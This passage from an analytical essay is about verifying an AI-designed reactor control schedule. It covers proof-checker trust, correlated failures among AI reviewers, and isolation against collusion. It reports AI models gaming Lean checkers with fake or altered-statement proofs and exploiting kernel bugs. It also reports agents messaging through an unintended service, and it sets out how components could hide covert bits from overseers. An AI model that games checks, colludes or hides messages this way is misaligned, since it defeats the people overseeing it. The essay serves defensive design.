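The software that runs the checker is a bigger concern. Lean offers a shortcut for long calculations, in which the kernel accepts the result of compiled code instead of checking each step, so the compiler must be trusted too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean's compiled code for one text operation disagreed with the operation's logical definition. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The error was not in the kernel, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled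 code. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair five days later. A plant could avoid such problems by forbidding the shortcut and accepting slower checks.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, correctly argues that anyone who relies on a Lean proof must also trust the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system the kernel runs on. It says the same of the layer that turns an AI model's output into Lean code, but that layer doesn't need to be trusted, provided that it cannot alter the statement or interfere with the checker. If it garbles a proof, the kernel rejects the result unless it is still a valid proof.

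The checker also has to run where the searcher cannot interfere with it. A Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean builds the file, often in the same process as the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Checking a proof the ordinary way, by building its file, can therefore run the searcher's code alongside the checker.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. But many checking services are built for speed. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly, and its documentation directs users with untrusted code to slower checkers that run in isolation.

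### Proofs of the wrong statement

The last part of the trusted base is the match between the statement the engineers asked about and the one the searcher proved, which even a perfect kernel doesn't check. On the Lean community's forum (Rute and Hernández, 2025), Hernández distinguished proofs whose statement "isn't even the correct one" from tricks that make Lean prove False, which a perfect kernel would stop.

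*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a programmer who cannot make a program work can often adjust what the program is supposed to do, but a repair to a broken proof must leave the theorem unchanged. If the theorem is false, no honest repair exists, so a searcher that gains only from success has a reason to change the theorem.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model being trained to write Lean proofs learned to produce fake ones that Lean accepted. The paper sorts the cheating into nine patterns and presents a tool that compares the structure of the original problem with that of the submitted proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a related shortcut for problems where the model has to supply an answer as well as a proof. The model restates the problem as its answer, and Lean accepts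 the proof although nothing has been solved, so training that rewards acceptance also rewards this shortcut.

This can also happen in everyday use. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned a mailing list of safety engineers that language models sometimes rewrite a question into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones prefers models that show their reasoning because he can see how they interpreted the question. That helps catch an honest misreading, but a deceptive model could leave the change out of its explanation.

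Other fake proofs keep the right statement but never prove it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a proof-writing model, exploited a bug in an older version of Lean. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the bug let one command report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's usual check. Lean's developers have since fixed it. None of these cases needed collusion, or even a plan to deceive, because training that rewards passing a check reinforces whatever passes.

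In May 2025 Rute (2025) set out what a secure checker would need. It should compare the theorem statements, trace the axioms, and never accept a bad proof, even if that means refusing a few good ones. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool first built to judge AI entries in mathematics competitions, does much of this. For the reactor it would work as follows:

1. The engineers write a challenge file containing the statement and its definitions, with a gap where the proof should go.
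2. The searcher submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what any programs inside it can reach, and exports the result as data.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, along with every definition they depend on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the exported proof to the kernel, outside the sandbox and away from the searcher's programs.

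The third and fifth steps keep the searcher's software away from the kernel, and the fourth catches altered statements. If the searcher redefined "temperature" to mean the average across the vessel, the definitions would no longer match and Comparator would reject the solution.

Comparator's own trusted base includes the sandbox and the challenge file. The engineers must not open the solution in Lean before running Comparator, because programs inside it might alter the challenge file. They also have to make sure that the challenge states the property they intend. If the challenge covers 24 minutes instead of 24 hours and the solution copies that statement, Comparator will not detect the mistake.

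Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and Lean's developers warn that another reviewer, possibly human, must always check those solutions. The reactor's schedule could be one such definition. A searcher might define it as "some schedule that is safe" and prove that one exists, which would give the plant no valve settings. It would be better for the searcher to submit the schedule first, as 1,440 numbers, one for each minute of the day. The release program could then copy those numbers into the challenge file, so the searcher would only have to supply the proof.

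### AI attacks on the kernels

None of this helps if the kernel accepts false proofs. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model guided by an expert, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly known as Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but the two searches did not have the same expert help, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two systems.

Failing to find bugs in Lean also did not show that it had none. On 22 July, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers noted that such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, and that the bug did not affect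 Comparator. A later release, Lean 4.34.0, fixed three more soundness issues that OpenAI had found by using AI to attack the system. An OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two separate proofs of False, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*.

AI models available in 2026 could find soundness bugs in one of the most widely used proof assistants, and the searcher in Dalrymple's plan might be much more capable. A searcher that knows of a usable kernel bug can get a false proof accepted without colluding with any other component. An auxiliary checker that reviews the world model and the specification won't catch this, because both can be flawless.

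A kernel is easier to test than a world model. If an AI model reports a dangerous gap in a world model's chemistry, a chemist may have to decide whether the gap is real. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, that is always an error, so nobody has to make a similar judgement. Engineers can therefore have AI models attack the kernel continuously and fix any bugs the models find. The attackers should not be copies of the searcher, because a copy that found a bug might hide it so the searcher could use it.

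The plant can also keep its old certificates and recheck them after each kernel fix. If a certificate that used to pass now fails, the engineers can investigate whether the searcher exploited the bug. Rechecking would come too late to prevent an accident with that schedule, but it could expose a dishonest searcher before it caused another. Running a second kernel from the start also adds protection, although one false proof in July 2026 passed two checkers.

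### Why a fixed program cannot collude

If a bug lets a false proof through, the kernel will accept that proof whether or not the searcher is honest. The kernel's output depends on the statement and the certificate, not on any prediction of what another component will do.

An auxiliary checker that is itself an AI model could collude with other components. It might approve an omission because it recognises the builder's style, because a comment in the world model persuades it, or because it expects the searcher not to reveal the omission. Engineers can reduce these influences by hiding the builder's identity and removing comments, but they cannot easily show that none remain.

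The people or AI models who write the proof checker can also collude with the proof searcher. An AI model that writes or updates the checker could plant a bug for the searcher to exploit. Dalrymple wants the checker to be formally verified, which makes a planted bug harder to hide as long as the proof that the checker is correct doesn't depend on the same model's tools. An engineer could also read all 300 lines of a checker like Metamath's in an afternoon, though not the millions of lines in the operating system that runs it.

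## Diverse components and correlated failure

If two reviewers or proof checkers each fail one time in *n*, both will fail one time in *n*² only if their failures are independent. Checkers that do the same job seldom fail independently, so adding a second one usually won't achieve that rate.

### What a small correlation costs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two checkers' failure rates. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the checkers fail on exactly the same cases. Then

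P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same case with probability 0.0001. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, that probability rises to 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.0031, which is 31 times as high. The table compares these checkers with a pair that each fail once in a million cases.

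| Correlation | Each fails once in 100 | Each fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both fail once in 10,000 | Both fail once in a trillion |
| 0.01 | Once in about 5,000 | Once in about 100 million |
| 0.1 | Once in about 920 | Once in about 10 million |
| 0.3 | Once in about 330 | Once in about 3.3 million |
| 1 | Once in 100 | Once in a million |

The last column is worrying for a plant that aims at one failure in a million days. When failures are rare, the first term of the formula is negligible and the joint rate is roughly ρ*p*. A second checker therefore divides the failure rate by at most about 1/ρ, however good the two checkers are. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the better pair fail together 10,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

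Correlations this small are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one omission in 10,000 gets past both reviewers, engineers would have to plant about 30,000 omissions and find that none got past both.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment they published in 1986. They gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and each student independently wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

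Knight and Leveson accepted each of the 27 programs only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one in 1,000 inputs.

Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with great confidence. Students at both universities had made some of the same mistakes.

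Their published counts also show how much a second program still helped. A program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two picked at random both failed on about 13. A plant that let either program block a launch would therefore have cut its failures by a factor of 54. This is a large gain, but independent failures would have given a factor of about 1,900. A majority vote among three programs would have cut failures by a factor of only 19.

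The correlation behind these figures is only about 0.02, but it made joint failures about 36 times as common as they would have been if failures were independent. It would have been easy to miss with a few thousand tests.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed that people who never meet can make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder for everyone.

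Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input *x*. Two programmers who work separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So the failures correlate even though the programmers have no contact or shared training.

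Suppose a tenth of the omissions from the reactor's world model involve unusual chemistry. A reviewer misses each of those with probability 0.1 and never misses anything else, so it misses one omission in 100 overall. Two such reviewers both miss one in 1,000, and three all miss one in 10,000. Each extra reviewer divides the risk by ten, whereas it would divide the risk by 100 if the reviewers' failures were independent.

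Suppose instead that 1% of omissions involve reactions that no published source mentions, and that every reviewer misses them. Each reviewer still misses one omission in 100, so tests of a single reviewer give the same score as before, but a hundred reviewers now catch no more omissions than one does. The side reaction above 390 K may be such a case. If so, only a reviewer with a different source of knowledge, such as a laboratory, would catch it.

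Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulty of an input for one method and its difficulty for the other. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If one reviewer works from published chemistry and misses only undocumented reactions, while another works from heat measurements and misses only reactions that release little heat, the only reactions both miss are undocumented ones that release little heat. This benefit has to come from a difference in method, so hiring more programmers of the same kind does not produce it.

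A recent case from cryptography seems to fit Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some systems produce a short proof that a program ran correctly, and a verifier checks the proof with challenges that the prover must not be able to predict. OtterSec (2026), a security firm, found the same class of bug in six of these systems. Each left out something that its challenges should have depended on, so a dishonest prover could get a false claim accepted. Rekt's *Default Settings* describes the six as independent implementations, with different teams, code and proof systems, so the requirement is evidently easy to get wrong even though it is easy to state.

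### How alike language models are

There is more reason to expect shared mistakes from language models than from Knight and Leveson's students, because the models learn from much of the same text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure how much models' mistakes overlap. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often even if they have nothing else in common.

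Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, compares the agreement they observe with what chance would produce:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over the questions. It is calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so it reflects how confident each model is in its answer. *c*_exp is the same quantity for two hypothetical models that have the same accuracy as the real ones and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and the maximum is 1.

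Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always answer with full confidence. By chance they would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so *c*_exp is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity affects judgement. Nine language models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. They measured the 39 models' true accuracy and similarity to each judge using a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For every judge, more similar models got higher marks, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84.

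Some of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

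A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given, so it passes mistakes it would also have made, even without favouritism in the human sense. Similarly, when the auxiliary checker reads a world model, it does not notice a missing side reaction that it would also have left out.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. They warn that people may come to rely more on AI oversight while the overseers come to share more blind spots. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two were less alike.

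### Shared developers, shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of models and asked how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | Helm leaderboard | HuggingFace leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 12.7% |
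| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42.3% |

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer when both err. On HuggingFace, a shared developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. They estimate that when two Helm models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement is about 13.5 points higher than that of an average pair.

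A designer who buys the best model from each of two companies avoids a shared developer but selects for high accuracy, which is associated with shared errors. Buying from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

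They also simulated a job market, which works rather like a panel of reviewers. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all of them. In the simulation, about 20% were. Some of that agreement may be good judgement, since some applicants fit a job badly, but the 20 models' rankings were clearly not independent.

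These numbers do not translate directly into ρ. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, whereas the plant needs a measure of how often two reviewers miss the same omission. A reviewer looking for omissions can fail only by reporting nothing, so two reviewers that miss the same omission always match. Part of the agreement may also come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. If an answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong and counted as agreeing, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

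Both papers also tested models that are now old, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If the trend they found has continued, models in late 2026 are more alike than those were.

### Choosing a second reviewer

The plant can estimate ρ for its own reviewers. Suppose engineers insert 10,000 omissions into copies of the world model, and two reviewers each miss 100 of them, including 31 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 0.0031, so ρ is about 0.3. If the reviewers were independent, both would have missed only about one omission.

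A good reviewer may therefore be better paired with a less accurate one if their errors are less correlated. Suppose the first reviewer misses 1% of omissions. One candidate for second reviewer also misses 1%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first reviewer's. Another misses 5%, but with a correlation of only 0.05, perhaps because its developer trained it on laboratory data instead of published papers. The formula gives a joint rate of 0.0031 with the first candidate and 0.0016 with the second, so choosing the less accurate candidate cuts the risk that both reviewers miss an omission by about half.

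Planted omissions are a limited test because people can plant only what they know about. A reaction missing from the literature will probably be missing from the engineers' test set as well, so the test will underestimate the correlation in the real plant. The engineers could reduce this problem by adding real omissions they later discover during operation or in the laboratory.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

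Diversity ought to work better for proof checkers than for language models, because proof checkers are small and their task is exactly defined. Lean's official kernel, written in C++, has several alternatives, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written mostly in Lean itself. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026). Nanoda had already caught a bug in the official kernel in 2022. A stronger argument, that an attacker would need to find the same bug in every kernel, was circulating by March 2026.

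On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle the question for almost a century. Both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the disproof.

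The disproof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who posted a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, reproduces much of the explanation by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel omitted a check on part of one unusual kind of definition, while nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part that the official kernel never inspected.

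Lean (2026) warned in its notice for version 4.32.2 that the kernel bug also worked against Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. Lean urged anyone who expects malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

nanoda's bug was no secret by then. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a fix had come out a week before the report about the official kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the kernel, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. On that view, bugs in different kernels come to light together because the same tools are searching all of them.

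lean4lean would not have helped. Its developers had ported its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel, and they had carried the bug across with it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states plainly that it is "not really an independent implementation". A designer who counted programming languages would have counted three independent kernels where there were two.

A kernel's ancestry does not reliably predict which bugs it shares, either. Lean's August notes for version 4.33.1 describe another false proof that passed the official kernel (Lean, 2026). This time nanoda, which was written separately, accepted it too, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a port of the official kernel, did not have the bug.

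The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean.

### What a second kernel adds

De Moura concludes in his explanation that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That is fair, but it is weaker than the claim from March. The attacker could use any bug in each kernel, even if the two bugs were different, as long as one proof could use both.

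Suppose an AI model needs 100 days to find a usable bug in either of two proof-checking kernels. If it could only try false proofs at random until one passed both, the second kernel would multiply its work. If it can study the kernels one at a time, it needs about 200 days, plus the time to combine the bugs. The second kernel then adds about 100 days, and a tenth would add about the same. This assumes that the bugs can be combined, which will sometimes be impossible.

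The attacker also needs both bugs to be usable at the same time. Suppose the attacker has a usable bug in each kernel for 5% of the year. If those periods are independent, they overlap for only about 22 hours a year. Breitner's suggestion is a reason to expect more overlap, and installing fixes slowly at the plant lengthens both periods. Anyone who had updated nanoda promptly in July would have had a kernel that rejected the Collatz disproof.

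The record since then supports running two kernels. According to Lean's own notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), several kernel bugs could get a false proof past Comparator unless an external checker such as nanoda also ran. In August, nanoda caught both of the OpenAI agent's proofs of False. It was also unaffected by a memory fault in the software that the official kernel runs on, because it does not use that software. A separate kernel can therefore protect against faults in the underlying software as well as errors in the logic.

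Kernels are fast enough that a plant could run a dozen and require all of them to accept a proof. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers, measured how long each takes to check Lean's main library of mathematics. In late November 2026, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda took 16, and the fastest took about one. The plant would have to tolerate some false alarms, since lean4lean rejected seven of the site's 150 valid proofs, but a searcher can often rewrite a valid proof that one kernel rejects so that it passes.

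The site listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one program, in languages that included COBOL and Fortran. Each was tested on 97 invalid proofs. Nine wrongly accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one, again far more overlap than chance would give. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected all 97. But anyone can download the tests and correct a checker until it passes, so a perfect score mainly shows that the checker's developers have dealt with known bugs.

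### Two compilers and one exact answer

In one case, an attack on a compiler, diversity gives a proof instead of a better probability. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the binary code a computer runs. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how a corrupted compiler could insert a back door whenever it compiles a certain target program. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts the whole attack into the new compiler. The source code of both programs stays clean, so nobody can find the attack by reading it.

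A compiler like that could plant a flaw in the reactor's proof checker even if every line of the checker's source were correct. David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test the first:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a fresh version of the suspect compiler.
2. Use the fresh version to compile the same source code again.
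3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The fresh version in step 1 will differ from the suspect binary, because the two compilers translate the same source differently. But if the second compiler translated the source correctly, the fresh version behaves as the source specifies. Its output in step 2 is therefore exactly what an untampered version of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source. If that output is identical to the suspect binary, the binary contains what the source describes and nothing else.

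Wheeler proved this formally in his 2009 doctoral dissertation and applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler. The proof assumes that the second compiler translates this particular source code correctly and contains no attack aimed at the first. The compilation must be deterministic, so its output cannot include the time of day. The engineers need the exact source code and must know how the developers built the suspect binary. The computer and the comparison program must also be trustworthy. If the two files differ, the cause may be an attack or only a forgotten setting.

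The test still works if the second compiler is slow, compiles other programs badly, or is even malicious towards them. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler too, so that it reproduces the first compiler's attack bit for bit. Engineers can make that very hard by choosing a second compiler so old that its makers could not have known about the first.

This works because a deterministic compiler has exactly one correct output for a given source. The reactor's world model and a reviewer's report have no single correct form. Two honest builders would write quite different world models, so a difference between them would prove nothing. Engineers can still compare several world models' predictions for one schedule and treat agreement as evidence, though not proof.

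Wheeler's method also can't detect flaws in the source code itself. If Lean's official kernel had been tested this way on 27 July, it could have passed, because the missing check was absent from its source code.

### Reviewers that see the flaw

The analysis so far covers checkers that fail to notice something. A second reviewer divides the risk from honest oversights by at most 1/ρ, and a second kernel adds the work of finding another bug for an adversary searching for a way through. A colluding reviewer has noticed the omission and approves the world model anyway, so the correlation between oversights doesn't affect its decision. The protection a second reviewer gives against collusion depends on whether both reviewers are willing to collude at the same time.

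Suppose two reviewers, when honest, both miss the same 0.31% of omissions, and there is a 1% chance that both are willing to cover for the builder. A planted omission then gets past them with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0031, or about 1.3%. Teaching the second reviewer different chemistry might cut the 0.31% to 0.01%, but the total would still be just over 1%. Only giving the reviewers different origins can reduce the 1%. For instance, if another developer pretrained one of them, a single bad training run wouldn't make both willing to cover for the builder.

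A plant guarding against both accidents and collusion therefore needs reviewers that differ in both knowledge and origin, and testing for one difference gives little evidence about the other. Models whose errors match may also predict one another more easily, which would help them collude, though neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested this.

Two kernels can fail together because of their author's dispositions, even though kernels have none themselves. An AI model that wrote both, in different languages and with different algorithms, could plant a bug in each and give the searcher a proof that exploits both bugs. Using two kernels therefore protects against this threat no better than using one.

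A diverse pair of reviewers can also expose a colluder. Suppose the second reviewer reports an omission that the first did not, and an honest reviewer would have missed it 1% of the time. If there was a 1% prior chance that the first reviewer was willing to cover for this omission, the chance that it did so is now about 50%. That is a strong reason to take it out of service and recheck everything it has approved. Two copies of one model would seldom provide this evidence, because they would usually both report the omission or both stay silent.

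## Isolation and the channels between components

A builder that plants a narrow gap in the world model gains nothing unless the searcher has information about where the gap is. If the gap affects one schedule in a trillion, about 40 bits are enough to identify that schedule, because a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and 40 answers can distinguish slightly more than a trillion cases. Isolation, which limits the information that can pass between components, has to keep those 40 bits from the searcher.

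### Six paths between components

Components can influence one another without a chat channel. The table lists six paths in the reactor's pipeline.

| Path | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files, such as a common working folder | Separate storage, with a fixed program that copies only approved files | Engineers must foresee what each component will need |
| The world model, which the builder writes and the searcher reads | A fixed program that rewrites it in a standard form, without comments or free choices of name and order | The searcher loses explanations that might speed up its work |
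| Certificates | Only the proof checker reads them, and everyone else gets its verdict | Other components cannot learn from successful proofs |
| Feedback, such as reviewers' reports | Reports that choose from a fixed list of answers | An honest builder takes longer to correct its mistakes |
| Stored memory | The same starting state for every case | Components repeat old mistakes |
| Common training | Models of different origins, assigned to jobs at random | More suppliers, and weaker models in some jobs |

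Withholding certificates from the other components gives the largest reduction in channel capacity. A 4-megabyte certificate, for example, holds 32 million bits, enough to repeat a 40-bit message 800,000 times. If the other components receive only the verdict, "accept" or "reject", they get one bit per schedule.

The searcher could still send a 40-bit message in 40 days, because it has some control over whether its certificates pass. If engineers replace any searcher that fails on more than 2% of days, each verdict carries at most 0.14 bits on average, and the message takes over nine months. The plant also has to keep its archive of old certificates where no AI model can read it.

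Restricting certificates does not stop the builder's message, because the builder sends it to the searcher through the world model. The searcher has to read the whole model, and any choice that the standard form leaves to the builder can carry information. Forty such choices are enough for the message. A model of a chemical plant involves thousands of judgements about what to include and in how much detail, so a standard form is unlikely to leave the builder with fewer than forty.

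The searcher can also pass information to the builder through the plant itself. The builder updates the world model from sensor records, which reflect the valve settings the searcher chose. With 100 possible settings for each of the day's 1,440 minutes, a schedule can carry nearly 9,600 bits. Limiting the searcher to a fixed list of 1,000 schedules would reduce that to about 10 bits, but the list might not include the best schedule.

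Restarting a component erases its memory only if nothing else preserves it. If developers later fine-tune a model on the pipeline's records, the model's weights may retain some information about earlier cases.

The plant can choose its builders and searchers at random as well as its reviewers. If one in five models in each of the three pools is willing to collude, all three chosen models will be willing in only one draw in 125. If every model has the same origin and disposition, choosing at random makes no difference.

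### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it sends none of the data to the program's owner. He noted that wrong answers are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can leak information through storage that others can read, through a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, or through a covert channel, an effect on the computer that nobody intended as a means of communication.

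Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Never calling another program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson considered such total isolation impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. His next rule is therefore that any program it calls must itself be trusted or confined. The customer must determine what goes into the remaining legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this.

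Isolating the components is difficult because an engineer has to find and block every channel between them. Lampson thought it unlikely that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Design documents list only the intended channels, so they leave out covert channels, which are by definition unintended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found each other through an internal service that the company's engineers had not meant them to use for messages.

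Blocking the channels can also slow the system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing the storage and legitimate channels has little effect on performance, but closing the covert ones seems to reduce it unreasonably. Lampson had suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

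Whether the reactor's engineers can accept a small leak depends on how long the message stays useful. Suppose they limit all the paths from builder to searcher to a combined one bit a day, and replace the world model every 30 days with one from a different builder. The searcher then receives at most 30 of the message's 40 bits, but those would narrow a trillion schedules to about 930, which might be few enough for a capable searcher to work out the rest. The total leaked before each replacement therefore has to be well below 40 bits. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill could reduce the leak through it to "a few bits or tens of bits", and tens of bits would be too many here.

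### Two suspects in separate rooms

Isolation can also help a weak referee detect a false claim. In an interactive proof, a referee with limited computing power asks a powerful, untrusted prover random questions. An honest prover can convince the referee of a true claim, but any prover trying to convince it of a false one will fail with high probability.

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) added a second prover. The two provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts they cannot send each other messages or see each other's exchanges with the referee. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and are then held in separate rooms and asked questions they could not have predicted.

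A colouring game shows how this works. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined in pairs by lines called edges. A valid three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Suppose two provers claim that a graph with 100 edges has a valid three-colouring. In each round:

1. The referee picks an edge at random and asks the first prover to colour both ends.
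2. The referee picks one of those ends at random and asks the second prover to colour it.
3. The provers pass if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's colour matches the first's at the point they share.

If a valid colouring exists, the provers can agree on one in advance and pass every round.

Now suppose that no valid colouring exists. The second prover sees only a single point, so its strategy for the round is a list with one colour for each point. (If it chooses at random, the argument applies to each list it might choose.) Since the list can't be a valid colouring, it gives at least one edge the same colour at both ends. The referee picks such an edge with probability at least 1/100. The first prover must give the edge's ends different colours, so it disagrees with the list at one end or both. With probability at least 1/2, the referee asks the second prover about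 an end where they disagree.

Each round therefore catches the provers with probability at least 1/200. They escape detection through 2,000 rounds with probability at most (199/200)^2,000, or about 0.00004. This bound holds even if they confer between rounds, as long as they cannot do so after seeing a round's questions.

If the provers can communicate after seeing the questions, the referee never catches them, because the first prover can name the edge and they can agree on two different colours for its ends.

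A single bit per round can be enough for the provers to cheat. If they prepare two faulty colourings and no edge is faulty in both, the first prover only has to signal which colouring to use. Such a pair exists for any graph that has a valid colouring with nine colours, because each of the nine can stand for a different ordered pair of the three allowed colours, one for each faulty colouring. Neighbouring points then have different pairs, so their colours differ in at least one of the two colourings. A limit of one bit per action would delay the builder's 40-bit message by over a month, but the bit it still allows could make this game worthless.

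Physicists have played related games in which the speed of light enforces the isolation. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) played one on a graph with 588 points and 1,097 edges. They placed two provers 390 metres apart, each with its own referee. Light takes 1.3 microseconds to travel that far, and the referees had their answers within 0.84 microseconds, so neither prover could have learned the other's question in time. They ran about half a million rounds in two seconds.

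AI models answer much too slowly for distance to keep them from communicating. If a model takes one second to answer, its partner has to be at least 300,000 km away, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, for no signal to reach it in that time. A pipeline has to rely on software and locked rooms instead, so it faces Lampson's difficulty again.

### What a second prover adds

Complexity theorists rate a proof system by the hardest problems it can handle. A referee with one prover can check exactly the problems that a computer could solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This result is the theorem IP = PSPACE.

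Ben-Or and colleagues did not know whether two provers were more powerful than one. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, which means that with two isolated provers, the referee can check exactly the problems whose true answers have proofs that a computer could verify in exponential time. These proofs may be exponentially long, so a problem stated in 100 symbols could need a proof with more lines than any computer could store. Theorists believe this class is much larger than the class the referee can check with one prover.

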